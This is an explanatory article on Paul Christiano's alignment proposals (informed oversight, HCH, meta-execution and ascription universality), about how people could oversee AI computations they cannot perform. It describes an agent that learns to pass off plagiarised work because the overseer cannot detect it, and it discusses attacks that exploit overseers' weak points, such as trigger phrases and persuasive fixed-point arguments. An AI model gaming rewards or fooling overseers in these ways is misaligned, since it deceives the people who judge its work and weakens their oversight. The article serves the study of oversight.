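# Meta-execution and ascription universality: can people oversee computations they cannot perform?

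## Why an overseer needs to know what the system it oversees knows

Meta-execution and ascription universality are two ideas from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Both concern how people could judge the work of a system that does things they cannot do themselves. An "overseer" here is the person or system that judges what an AI does and rewards, permits or blocks it. In meta-execution, which dates from 2016, a person directs a large computation in small steps without seeing the whole problem. Ascription universality, which followed in January 2019, is a preliminary definition of an overseer that knows everything a given program can be said to know. The hope behind both ideas is that people, suitably organised, could understand and vouch for any computation an AI runs.

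Paul Christiano wrote them. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then went to the Alignment Research Center, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed him. He wanted an aligned system that could compete with an unaligned one, so that nobody would have to choose between a safe AI and a useful one.

### The informed oversight problem

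Many AI systems learn from reward. The system produces an output, an overseer scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Even an overseer who is much cleverer than the system can miss something bad in an output and so fail to mark it down.

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent trained to write stories that copies a good one from an obscure book. The overseer reads and writes better than the agent and would punish plagiarism severely if she recognised it, but she can recognise it only if she has come across that book. If the library holds ten million books and she has time to look through ten thousand, her chance of finding the right one is one in a thousand, while the agent needed only that one book. So she rewards the story as original work, and training teaches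 the agent to copy more.

Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and undetected copying earns a lot of it, so the agent can learn to copy without plotting anything. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that optimisation pressure on AI systems that do research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

In the story case, if the overseer knew which book the agent had used, she could fetch it and compare a page or two in five minutes. The agent knows which book it used, but she doesn't. The general problem is how to make the overseer know whatever the agent knows about how good its action is. Following Christiano, MIRI called this the problem of informed oversight.

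*Informed oversight*, a wiki entry by jessicat (2016), states the condition generally. Let y be the agent's output, U(y) its true value, and B(y) the reward the overseer gives. If the agent cannot predict where B(y) will differ from U(y), then as far as it can tell, pursuing reward is the same as pursuing true value, and the incentive is sound. The copied story breaks this condition because the agent can predict that the overseer will give a high score to a story that is worthless as original work.

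An overseer who can do a task herself may still be unable to judge the agent's work. In one of jessicat's examples, the agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid, which has value only if it belongs to some complete solution. The agent has worked out a complete solution and shows a few cells of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it has many solutions, and hers mostly disagree with the agent's cells, so she cannot tell whether those cells belong to a complete solution. A cryptographic example is starker. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the overseer values only strings that such a function produces from inputs beginning with 111, an agent that started from such an input knows its string qualifies, but she has no practical way to tell from the string alone.

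The agent could submit a report along with the story. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists a similar problem as an open research topic, namely how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess it accurately. But the same overseer would also have to judge whether the report is honest and complete. She could instead look at how the agent arrived at the story. That is simple if the agent fetched the book from an external library that keeps a log. It is much harder if the agent absorbed the book during training, because the text is then somewhere in the weights of a neural network and no log points to it.

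She could also refuse to reward anything she does not understand. Christiano objects that this cautious policy gives up too much. Suppose an agent has learned from a large amount of data that an action reliably works, but the reason it works is very hard to find. The cautious overseer forbids the action. By the time she has enough help to find the reason, more capable agents are using actions whose reasons are even harder to find. Taylor and colleagues cite him for the general worry that if alignment techniques do not scale with intelligence, a large gap opens between what people can achieve safely with machine learning and what they can achieve efficiently.

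Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still poses the problem of informed oversight in the same form: the overseer must know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output, and must always judge correctly whether to endorse that output. Meeting both conditions would rule out misaligned behaviour but not accidents, because an AI can cause harm that neither it nor the overseer foresaw. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives an example from software: a chief executive with no technical training supervises a coding agent that proposes to rewrite the login system. The agent inspects the code, which she cannot do, and finds a hidden timing fault that the rewrite will expose. She will learn of the fault later, from failed logins and angry users.

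### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Christiano proposes building an overseer with that much knowledge out of many small contributions, starting from an ordinary person.

Amplification means making a more capable question-answerer out of many calls to a weaker one. The research group Ought, in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, illustrates it with a multiplication, 351 × 5019. Imagine that nobody involved is willing to do more than a line or two of arithmetic. The person at the top splits the question and sends each part to someone else, who may split it again:

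- What is 351 × 5019?
  - What is 300 × 5019?
    - What is 3 × 5019? Answer: 15,057
    - Answer: 1,505,700
  - What is 50 × 5019? Answer: 250,950
  - What is 1 × 5019? Answer: 5,019
  - Answer: 1,761,669

Each helper sees only one question, and the person at the top just adds up three numbers. Multiplication is a toy example. The tasks Ought had in mind were more like explaining why a character in a book acted as she did, or working out how to invest $100,000 to do the most good. Each person would work for 15 minutes.

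A tree of people is far too slow and expensive to use for everything, so amplification is paired with distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate the slow amplified system. Developers begin with a model that imitates one person's unaided answers. They let the person put several questions to that model while he works, and they record the better answers he now gives. They then train a new model to give those answers directly, let the person consult the new model, and repeat the process. If every imitation were perfect, the model after ten rounds would answer in one step what would otherwise take a tree with ten levels of helpers. In each round, the person and his helpers can also oversee the model in training. The problem of informed oversight arises here because training may have taught the model things that nobody in the amplified system knows, even though that system is supposed to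 be wiser.

This loop approximates an ideal called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post first published in January 2016, Christiano asks the reader to imagine a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

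Christiano's readers raised one of these problems at once. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, every copy of him does the same, and no question gets answered. The tree produces answers only if Hugh answers the easy questions himself and breaks the harder ones into smaller questions to pass down. Christiano conceded that if the questions never become easy enough to answer directly, the definition fits several patterns of answers rather than specifying one system, and someone has to rule out the bad ones.

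A reader proposed a finite version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions of the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of one person's work. Christiano guessed that such a tree could go roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he had said that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough for anybody to become fluent even in calculus. The total number of person-days does not settle whether a billion people, each with only a day to learn, could together understand what a physicist does.

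His guess also depended on the people being able to use pointers, which belong to a richer version called strong HCH. In the plain version, Hugh sends a question, gets an answer, and the copy is gone. In strong HCH, he can exchange several messages with the same copy, so he can ask what an answer meant or follow it up without explaining everything from the beginning. Ought treats each stage of such a conversation as a separate snapshot, so Hugh can return to the copy as it was before his last question and ask something different.

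A pointer is a label that stands for a message or an agent whose contents the reader has not seen. Without pointers, every message has to be short enough for one person to read, so the tree cannot even sort a list of a million entries. With them, Hugh receives the request "sort [list]", opens the label, and finds the first entry and another label for the rest, which he can pass to a helper without opening. People can pass a whole book through the tree this way while each reads only a few sentences. Meta-execution extends this idea. It is a form of HCH in which each person sees only short messages with pointers and decides what the computation should do next.

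### Carrying out, checking and knowing

An overseer might carry out the program an AI runs, check the program's output, or know what the program knows. People easily confuse these, and much of the argument over Christiano's proposals depends on distinguishing them.

Enough people with pointers can carry out any program. Ought gives the argument in terms of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each person reads the current symbol and the machine's state, looks up the rule, writes a symbol and hands over to the next person. But this is only emulation, because the people go through the steps without learning what the program's internal states imply about the world. A crowd could execute the story-writing agent by hand and produce the same stolen story word for word without anyone in the crowd knowing that it was stolen.

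Looking at the result is enough to check a completed Sudoku, but not much other work, and people are poor judges of when they have checked enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw coding agents. They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but they never obtained the particular evidence that would have revealed a defect with no visible symptoms, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied greatly. They worked without the tree of helpers that amplification provides, so the study doesn't show whether amplification works, but it does show that people can check extensively and still miss the relevant fact.

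To know what a program knows, an overseer must have the facts that the program's behaviour relies on, stated in terms the overseer can use. In the story case, the overseer needs to know that the text comes from a certain book. The overseer doesn't need a full account of the program, such as how the agent stores or retrieves the text. But being able to emulate the program is not enough, and the overseer's knowledge must include facts that no inspection of the output would reveal.

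Christiano introduced ascription universality in the post *Towards formalizing universality*, which opens with the question of whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding. By "reasoning" he meant more than following steps mechanically, since an overseer who merely runs a program has not learned what the program learned.

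When he wrote the post, Christiano was hopeful that an overseer with access to the data that shaped a program could come to know what the program learned from it, without needing vastly more computation. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* questions the reliance on small steps by comparing it to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese characters but understands no Chinese. A crowd working on tiny pieces may likewise run a mind that none of its members understands. Others doubt that sound reasoning can always be explained, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists arguments that humans cannot evaluate among the hazards of letting AI systems do alignment research. Still others hold that human understanding should not be required, because a method that works directly on a program's inner structure might establish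 what matters for safety even if no person could follow the program's reasoning.

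## How meta-execution lets a person direct a computation too large to see

Amplification needs rules for how copies of a person should work together, and Christiano proposed meta-execution as one set of rules. It starts with a competent person who has good values, such as Hugh, and aims to combine copies of him into a system that has the same values but is more capable and harder to fool. In practice, most of the copies would be a model trained to imitate him. Hugh decides what should happen next in one small piece of a computation, other copies do the same for other pieces, and thousands or millions of these decisions together produce the answer.

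### Messages and the four operations

A message consists of text and pointers to other messages or to copies of Hugh. Christiano names pointers after colours, so a message representing a long list might read "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]".

The computation begins with a single message, which asks what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. The input is whatever has just come in from outside, perhaps a book and a question about it. The state is what the system remembers from before. A fresh copy of Hugh gets the message and sees its text and the two labels. He can then do one of four things:

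- look at another part of the tree, by opening a pointer and reading the message behind it
- create a new copy of himself who has seen nothing yet, and get a pointer to that copy
- send a message to a copy and see the reply
- write a reply of his own and stop

After any of the first three, he sees the result and chooses again. His reply goes to whoever asked him. The first copy is at the top of the tree, so his reply determines what the whole system does.

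Pointers to copies are useful because a copy can make judgements that are hard to write down. Suppose [blue] is a copy who has learned what makes a flat pleasant to live in. Hugh can then ask for the best item in a list of flats "according to [blue]", and whoever does the sorting can ask [blue] to compare pairs of flats without knowing anything about flats themselves.

### Why nothing changes in place

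If Hugh sends the message "sort the list [purple]", he gets back something like "the sorted version is [black]". The pointer [purple] still leads to the unsorted list, because nobody in the system can alter a message. They can only write new ones, which may reuse parts of the old ones.

Programmers call this style functional, and Christiano notes that his scheme closely resembles Lisp, an old programming language of that kind. He chose it because it limits what each person has to know. If copies could overwrite one another's data, Hugh would have to know who else was using a list, and what they expected to find there, before he changed it. Programs have different conventions about this, and he would have to know the right one from the start. If nobody can change anything, he needs to know only who asked him a question and what reply would help. Ought gives the same reason, arguing that it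 is no longer clear what good behaviour would be when a change can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the person who asked.

The rule applies to copies as well as messages, which is why Hugh can go back to an earlier snapshot of a copy. This is easy with software but impossible with a human worker, so Ought instead saves the page the worker was working on. A different worker then reads the notes on the page and continues. Anything the first worker was thinking but did not write down is lost, which Ought thinks is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes.

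### From a reply to an action, within a budget

The first copy's reply is a message and may consist mostly of pointers, so an ordinary computer program has to turn it into something the system can do. The program submits two questions, first what string of characters the system should output and then what state it should end up in. The state is already a message, so it needs no conversion and becomes the [red] of the next round. The system can hold a conversation even though its messages never change, because the whole computation runs again with a new state and a new input each time the user writes something.

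The string takes more work. The program asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and so on to the end. It finds each character's code number, which computers use to represent it, by asking questions with only two possible answers, such as whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd. It can then ask the same questions about half the number, rounded down, and continue until it reaches zero. The letter H has the code 72, so the replies are that 72, 36 and 18 are even, 9 is odd, 4 and 2 are even, and 1 is odd. The program reaches zero after 15 questions. If a reply is neither of the two permitted answers, the program asks again. It never has to interpret a free-form sentence, because the copies do all of the interpreting.

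A careless copy could go on asking for help forever, so the first copy starts with a budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Looking at a message uses one operation, and so does sending one. The sender must also give the recipient part of his budget to use on the answer, and the recipient can return what he doesn't use. A copy with nothing left must reply at once. He may reply that he ran out, explain why and ask for more.

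### Finding the largest of eight numbers

Suppose a copy of Hugh receives the message "What is the largest of entries 1 to 8 of [list]?" He can split the job without opening the list. He asks one new copy for the largest of entries 1 to 4 and another for the largest of entries 5 to 8. Each replies with a pointer to a number, which he leaves unopened. He sends both pointers to a third copy, asks which number is larger, and passes on the reply. He has used three operations, two requests for a largest number and one for a comparison.

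The copies below him do the same with four entries and then with two, until each range contains a single entry. A copy that gets a single entry reads the number, which takes one operation, and replies with a pointer to it. To compare two numbers, a person opens two pointers, which takes two operations.

| Job | Copies | Operations each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a range in two | 7 | 3 | 21 |
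| Read one number | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Compare two numbers | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| All jobs | 22 | | 43 |

With n numbers there are n − 1 splits of 3 operations each, n readings of 1 each and n − 1 comparisons of 2 each, so the total is 3(n − 1) + n + 2(n − 1) = 6n − 5. A million numbers take about 6 million operations, and nobody sees more than two of the numbers. With eight numbers, the first copy needs 43 operations. He uses 3 himself, and gives 19 to each half and 2 to the copy who compares.

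This count assumes that a copy can fetch an entry by its position in one look. If the list comes as nested messages, such as "the list made of [left] and [right]", each copy who splits a list must first open it to find the two halves. That adds one operation per split, which raises the total to 50 for eight numbers and about 7 million for a million numbers.

With nested messages, though, every copy who splits a list sees the same words, whatever the list contains. Ought points out that if a person chose an action without opening a pointer, the same choice is right whatever the pointer refers to. The system can therefore save the choice and reuse it. Hugh would have to decide only once how to split a list, and a computer could repeat his decision for the remaining splits, but someone would still have to look at the numbers to compare them.

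### The level of indirection

Christiano sums up meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a level of indirection. Annotated functional programming supplies the messages, which mix text with pointers and never change. Strong HCH supplies the copies, who can hold longer conversations and pass pointers to one another. The search for the largest number used only these two, since its first copy could read the question. With the level of indirection, the first copy can't read the question. He learns only that there is some input, [blue], and has to direct a computation that finds out what the input asks for and what the system should do about it.

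Donovan, a reader trying to understand the scheme in detail, found this part especially confusing and asked what meta-execution would look like without it. Donovan guessed that the tree would then start from the specific question instead of the generic one about what to do next. Donovan also suggested that the first two parts mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure.

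Ought's account starts with any system in which copies of a person work on questions. Whenever the system needs a decision, it shows a copy some context, and the copy picks an action. Meta-execution replaces that copy with a stand-in, which passes a new question, "What action should we take in context [1]?", to a second system of copies and returns their answer. Every decision in the outer system now comes from a whole tree of people in the inner one. The people in the inner system also see the context in pieces. The pointer [1] leads to "the question that starts with word [2] and continues with words [3]", and [2] leads to a word described by its first letter and the rest of its letters. Eventually somebody opens a pointer and finds the letter R, the start of "Read this book and tell me why x did y". Christiano's code has the same structure, written as Meta(HCH(A, n)), where A makes the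 individual decisions, n is the budget, HCH(A, n) is the tree of copies and Meta is the indirection.

In the example with eight numbers, a team would replace the copy who split the first range. One member might work out that the input is a question, another that it asks for the largest of something, and another where the range begins and ends. Together they would choose the action "ask for the largest of entries 1 to 4". If a team needed 100 operations for each decision, the original 43 operations would become more than 4,300.

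Ought mentions two benefits in return. An action chosen without seeing the whole context can be reused in many contexts, as with the saved decision about splitting lists. And if seeing the whole context would make a person malfunction, a team that analyses it piece by piece may avoid the problem. Donovan's guess about security fits Ought's account but leaves out reuse.

These rules don't require anyone to divide the work. A copy can keep sending messages to the same helper, so Hugh could hand the entire question to one helper and tell him to work until he finishes. If the helper is a model that training has already made more capable than Hugh, this might be the best way to get a good answer. Hugh can follow an instruction not to do this, but he gives up some capability by keeping the pieces small.

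### Why each person sees so little

Any human judge has weak points. Threats, trickery, an interface bug or a very strange sentence can make a sensible person judge badly. Training that searches hard for outputs a person will approve is likely to find these weak points, and a model that imitates the person will have them too.

More copies don't necessarily help. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that a copy of him goes wrong by chance on one day in a million. A large group can cope with this, because it will rarely have more than one bad member at a time. But if a clever argument convinces him to sabotage the work, ten copies who read it will all do the same.

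He uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Security here means how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. Each round of amplification should multiply that difficulty. If every round doubled it, an attack would be about a thousand times harder after ten rounds, whereas adding a fixed amount of work each round would increase the difficulty too slowly to help much.

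Small pieces might achieve this because only a few copies see bits of the raw input exactly as an attacker wrote them. The rest see messages written by other copies, who try not to write anything that would cause another copy to make a mistake. The attacker's input still influences those messages, but the attacker has to overcome the copies' effort as well as find a weak point.

Christiano's simplest example is a magic phrase. Suppose that Hugh fails badly whenever he reads or even thinks of the words "not playing solitaire", and doesn't know this about himself. An attacker sends a text that contains the phrase. In meta-execution, the text arrives as a string with a list of characters behind a pointer. Copies of Hugh group the characters into words, and a separate copy sees each word and can answer questions about it. Other copies work out the meaning and write it as "the assertion that [x]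 satisfies property [y]". Behind [y] is "does not satisfy the property [z]", and behind [z] is "is currently performing action [w]". The group has now understood the sentence, possibly without any member seeing the three words together.

Somebody could still write the phrase by accident later in the computation, or an attacker could try to cause this. Hugh doesn't know which phrase to avoid, so all he can do is make his wording hard to predict by choosing randomly among different ways to say the same thing. The attacker then has to create a situation where a copy is likely to write one particular odd phrase despite this randomness. If the phrase appears only rarely and by chance, the group can treat it like any other random failure.

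Christiano accepts that no defence would work if the fatal words were as common as "one more", because Hugh would be too fragile to begin with. He also accepts that analysing every message word by word would take a lot of work, which he would spread over several rounds of amplification. One round breaks a long message into sentences, and another breaks the sentences into words.

### How simple an attack could be

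*Universality and security amplification* also tries to make the argument more exact by assigning every question a complexity. A group answers a question by breaking it into less complex ones, until it reaches questions too simple to break down further, which have complexity k₀. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person. If k_A is larger than k₀, every attack is complex enough for the group to break into simpler pieces until all the pieces are safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

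Christiano defines a question's complexity by imagining that someone picks a question at random, using a mixture of strategies that are not deliberately hostile. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so less likely questions count as more complex. Half the time, the strategy is to pick another question at random and then pick one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it.

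This last strategy makes subquestions simple. "When did [a] happen?" could come up in asking whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each parent question adds to the probability of picking the subquestion, so that probability is greater than the sum of the parents' probabilities divided by 2N. If no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of that sum, the subquestion is more probable than any of its parents, and therefore simpler. With N = 16 the fraction is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the question it came from. The pointer [a] helps by hiding which event the parent was about.

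Christiano says that this can't be the right definition and expects a better one. The argument also depends on the simplest questions being safe, which he supports with a rough estimate rather than test results. One person writing a test question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspects that testers who look for trouble would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so checking whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person seems feasible to him. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where between the two the attacks would begin.

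Dividing work into small pieces loses some skills even if all of this succeeds. A bilingual person translates a French sentence largely by feel and can't explain how, so he can't divide the skill among people who each see a word or two. Christiano, who credits the example to Wei Dai, proposes to go on splitting anyway and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and be able only to recommend consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion or so most common questions. He hopes that such an overseer could still direct a system that learns French from the outside world, but somebody then has to weigh the benefits of using outside expertise against the risks.

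### Persuasive arguments and opaque intuitions

Cutting a text into words does not protect against an argument that is wrong but convincing, because at some point somebody has to decide whether the argument is good. Christiano expects that Hugh can safely judge arguments that people make, because such arguments usually leave him better informed. A much more intelligent system might produce arguments that could persuade him of almost anything.

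Meta-execution would have to divide up that decision. Hugh would ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], with all three behind pointers, and then look at the record of steps that led to the conclusion, instead of reading the whole argument and noticing that it feels right. Christiano calls an argument bad if it persuades Hugh, but Hugh would think it shouldn't have if he fully understood how it did. Hugh can apply this standard to the record. If a single step is at fault, the group can split it further. But the record might mislead him too.

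An attacker could exploit this with an argument that convinces Hugh when he reads it, when he reviews the record of it, when he reviews the record of that review, and so on without end. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If one exists, further rounds of amplification can't make an attack harder than finding the fixed point. In a comment on Christiano's post about HCH, a reader later raised a similar possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

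Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument with this property. He also wasn't sure that such an argument would count as an attack, since one that survives so much scrutiny may be convincing for good reasons. His failure to find an example is only weak evidence that none exists, because the danger would come from systems that are better than he is at constructing arguments. He thought it much more likely that people wouldn't manage to judge arguments piecemeal and would have to go back to reading them whole.

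Intuitions that nobody can break down pose a different difficulty. Hugh may be able to answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to say anything about how. Most of these answers may be right, though a few may be badly wrong. For instance, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might upset him so much that he answers irrationally, and an attacker could make an important decision depend on that answer.

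The group can still be careful with Hugh's answer. It can ask him many versions of the question with the details changed, study how he responds to similar questions, and look for reasons his intuition might be unreliable in this case. It can also treat his reaction as one piece of evidence among others, so that a single alarming thought experiment doesn't settle the matter. These precautions work best against errors that depend on how the question is phrased. If Hugh's intuition is wrong in the same way for every version, his answers will agree with one another and he will look reliable. Christiano replies that if an intuition passes every such test, it is no longer clear what grounds there are for calling it a weakness.

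### Running a program without learning what it knows

A group can go wrong even if every member behaves well. Suppose that a copy of Hugh asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. He then asks which action is best according to that description. Each question is harmless alone, but together they start a search for the action that scores highest on an approximate description of the user's values, and nothing in that search favours letting the user correct it. Christiano concluded that the people in the tree would need both good sense and an understanding of which kinds of optimisation are dangerous. He doubted that existing people could reliably avoid those kinds without further theoretical work. He also came to think that meta-execution can't work on its own.

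The procedure is about as powerful as any way of running programs can be. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves two results about its power, assuming that the models imitate perfectly and the person makes no mistakes. Even without pointers, the tree can settle any question that a program could settle in a time exponential in the length of the question. It does this by asking about one step of the program's run at a time. A question about step 1,000,000 is short, and the person who receives it can work out the answer from three questions about step 999,999. With pointers, the tree can settle every question that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually. But the tree is still only emulating the program, and the person responsible for step 1,000,000 may not learn whether the program is playing chess or designing a poison.

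Ought considers a remedy it calls reflection. A copy of Hugh could issue a command that returns a pointer to the entire tree of work so far, then create helpers to ask questions about it, such as whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million possibilities. The group could then look for problems that no member would notice from his own place in the tree. But the helpers also see only small pieces of what they are examining. Ought suspects a circular difficulty. The group could use reflection to find and fix its own failures if it could already reason well about large computations in small steps, but it may need reflection to learn to reason that way.

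## What it would mean to know everything a program knows

Most programs never state a belief, so asking whether an overseer knows everything a program knows requires some account of what the program knows. *Towards formalizing universality* offers one. Christiano attributes beliefs to the overseer and to the program by different methods, then compares the two sets from the viewpoint of someone who has to decide which to trust. Parts of the definition are quite informal.

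### Asking the overseer, interpreting the program

The beliefs of the overseer, A, are easier to define. Christiano chooses a language, such as English with compound phrases of any length, asks A questions in it, and treats the answers as A's beliefs. If A is asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes and answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", then that is what A believes. This method would misjudge a liar or someone who spoke only Spanish, but people who rely on A can use only what A tells them, so A shouldn't get credit for knowing facts A can't state.

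The program, C, can be any computation, including one that nobody designed to answer questions. An ascribed belief is one that someone attributes to C by reasonably interpreting its behaviour or internal state. If C gives answers in some code, one can decode them and take them at face value, or work out what C would have to believe to give them. If C plays chess, one can assume it is trying to win and infer what it must believe for its moves to make sense, perhaps that black wins a certain line of play.

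We can also judge what C knows by how its output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 for 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then in some sense C knows that 113327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anybody can make this precise. The number couldn't have been composite, so it is unclear what "would have" means.

The same methods work on parts of a program. If a component arranges data in memory, we can attribute beliefs to it about how the rest of the program will use that data.

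These methods will often ascribe different beliefs to the same program. The beliefs ascribed to the chess program, for example, depend on whether we interpret it as trying to win or trying to play like a human. Christiano thinks that even a human has no single set of "real" beliefs, so rather than choose one method, he requires the overseer to do better than every set of beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

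### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Requiring A's estimate of every quantity to be closer to the truth than C's would be too strict a test of doing better. No overseer could pass it, because learning a true fact can make an estimate worse. Suppose two friends have the same beliefs until one of them notices that the street is wet. She now thinks it more likely that it rained, but the street is wet because a street cleaner has just driven past. Her estimate about rain is now worse than her friend's, even though she knows everything her friend knows and one more true fact. Christiano would have liked to compare knowledge directly, but he had no workable definition of knowledge or of justified belief.

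So he compares beliefs from a viewpoint. Take an engineer who has to decide whether to rely on A. From her viewpoint, A's beliefs epistemically dominate C's if she adopts A's estimate of every quantity, whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs. In symbols, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

E[X] is the engineer's estimate of X, the average of its possible values weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If X is a statement, it counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so her estimate is the probability she gives it. E₁ stands for A's estimates of every quantity, and E₂ for those ascribed to C. Φ is a piece of information about these two sets of estimates, such as "A's estimate of X is about 0.7 and C's is about 0.2". The upright bar means "given". The left side is her estimate of X once she has that information,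 and the right side is what she then expects A's estimate to be.

"Bounded" means that X can't take arbitrarily large values, so a tiny chance of an enormous value can't dominate the average. "Nice" means simple to define and "open", a term from topology which means, roughly, that when Φ is true, one can confirm it by reading finitely many table entries to finitely many decimal places.

The second restriction is meant to avoid paradoxes, though it may not be enough. Let X be the statement "A's estimate of this statement is below one half". If the engineer learns that A's estimate is about 0.3, she knows that X is true and can't agree with A. Christiano admits that the condition becomes tricky when X depends on what A or C does.

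Dominance also depends on how the estimates are produced. Two programs might produce identical tables, one by careful calculation and the other by printing answers its programmer guessed. The engineer might trust the calculation and not the guess, even if the guess happened to be right.

### An accurate overseer that fails the test

Suppose that X is a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. C has a signal about it that is right 80% of the time, and A has an independent signal that is right 90% of the time. The engineer knows all this. In 1,000 such cases, she would expect the following:

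| A's signal | C's signal | Cases | X is true in | Best estimate of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 370 | 360 | 36/37 ≈ 0.97 |
| true | false | 130 | 90 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 |
| false | true | 130 | 40 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 |
| false | false | 370 | 10 | 1/37 ≈ 0.03 |

If A ignores C, it reports 0.9 when its own signal is "true" and 0.1 when it is "false". Taken alone, these reports are well calibrated, because X is true in 450 of the 500 cases where A reports 0.9. But if the engineer learns that A reports 0.9 and C reports 0.2, her estimate is 9/13, about 0.69, because X is true in only 90 of the 130 such cases. The left side of the equation is then 0.69 and the right side is 0.9, so dominance fails even though A is more accurate than C.

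If A also uses C's signal, it reports the figures in the last column. When A's signal is "true" and C's is "false", A reports 9/13, and so does the engineer. Their numbers match in the other three rows too. Conditioning on vaguer information, such as "C's report is below one half", only averages over rows where they already match, so the condition holds for X.

C's signal never changes A's best guess about whether X is true, so that guess is right in 900 of 1,000 cases whether or not A uses the signal. The signal does change A's confidence, which affects decisions. If a bet costs 80 cents and pays a dollar when X is true, an A that ignores C would recommend it even in the 130 cases where C's signal is "false". Those 130 bets would cost $104 and pay back $90.

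An overseer can therefore be right much more often than the system it oversees and still approve the wrong things in the few cases where that system has information the overseer lacks. The overseer who rewarded the copied story was in this position.

### Matching the overseer to the program

No single overseer can dominate every program, because programs can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with one overseer, A[C], for each program C. The family is ascription universal, from the engineer's viewpoint and in a given language, if the answers of each A[C] dominate every set of beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

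He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. The universal Turing machine is a precedent, since it can run any other Turing machine with only a modest slowdown. For a version of HCH with perfect optimisation, he aims for a tree with budget kn to dominate one with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1.

In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. Two programs of equal complexity therefore get the same overseer, which can't inspect either program and must compensate with perfect optimisation. One of Christiano's candidates uses HCH both to score advice and to answer questions. Given a question, the system searches every possible piece of advice about as long as C's description, picks the one that scores highest, and uses it to answer. Nobody could run this search, but it lets us ask whether people could use the best possible advice if they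 had it.

In the practical version, optimisation is limited, but A[C] gets C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate between two AI systems before a human judge. The debaters could share the network's weights and internal activity throughout its training.

Christiano doesn't expect a practical procedure to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He therefore asks separately whether the procedure would succeed with perfect optimisation and whether access to C's internals can make up for imperfect optimisation. He concentrates on the first question, and doubts that any of his candidates would be universal without further mechanisms.

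### Why running the program is not enough

Suppose that A[C] only emulates C and repeats its output. If C is a chess program, A can report C's next move correctly. But one reasonable interpretation also attributes to C the belief that black wins a certain line of play. If the engineer asks A about that line, A has no basis for an estimate and might as well say 0.5. She then learns that C's ascribed estimate is 0.95. Since she knows that C plays very well, she raises her own estimate far above 0.5, and the equation fails.

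Christiano's most extreme example is a program that answers questions about a room with two people in it, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom. The program has predicted well in the past, so the engineer has reason to trust it, and one can ascribe to it extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob. An overseer that emulates the program gets an enormous list of particles and their movements. If the engineer asks whether Bob is about to leave, the overseer can't tell her, even though the list determines the answer. It would need a way to translate facts about atoms into facts about people, which Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis.

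The overseer, A, has to know what C knows even when C's methods are opaque. Suppose that C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a large set of images correctly, and then runs that program on a new image. Even if nobody understands how the program works, its success gives some reason to trust it. If it seems to have detected a curve typical of pictures of dogs, the engineer will expect the curve to be there, so A has to know about the curve too.

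### Facts that only the engineer knows

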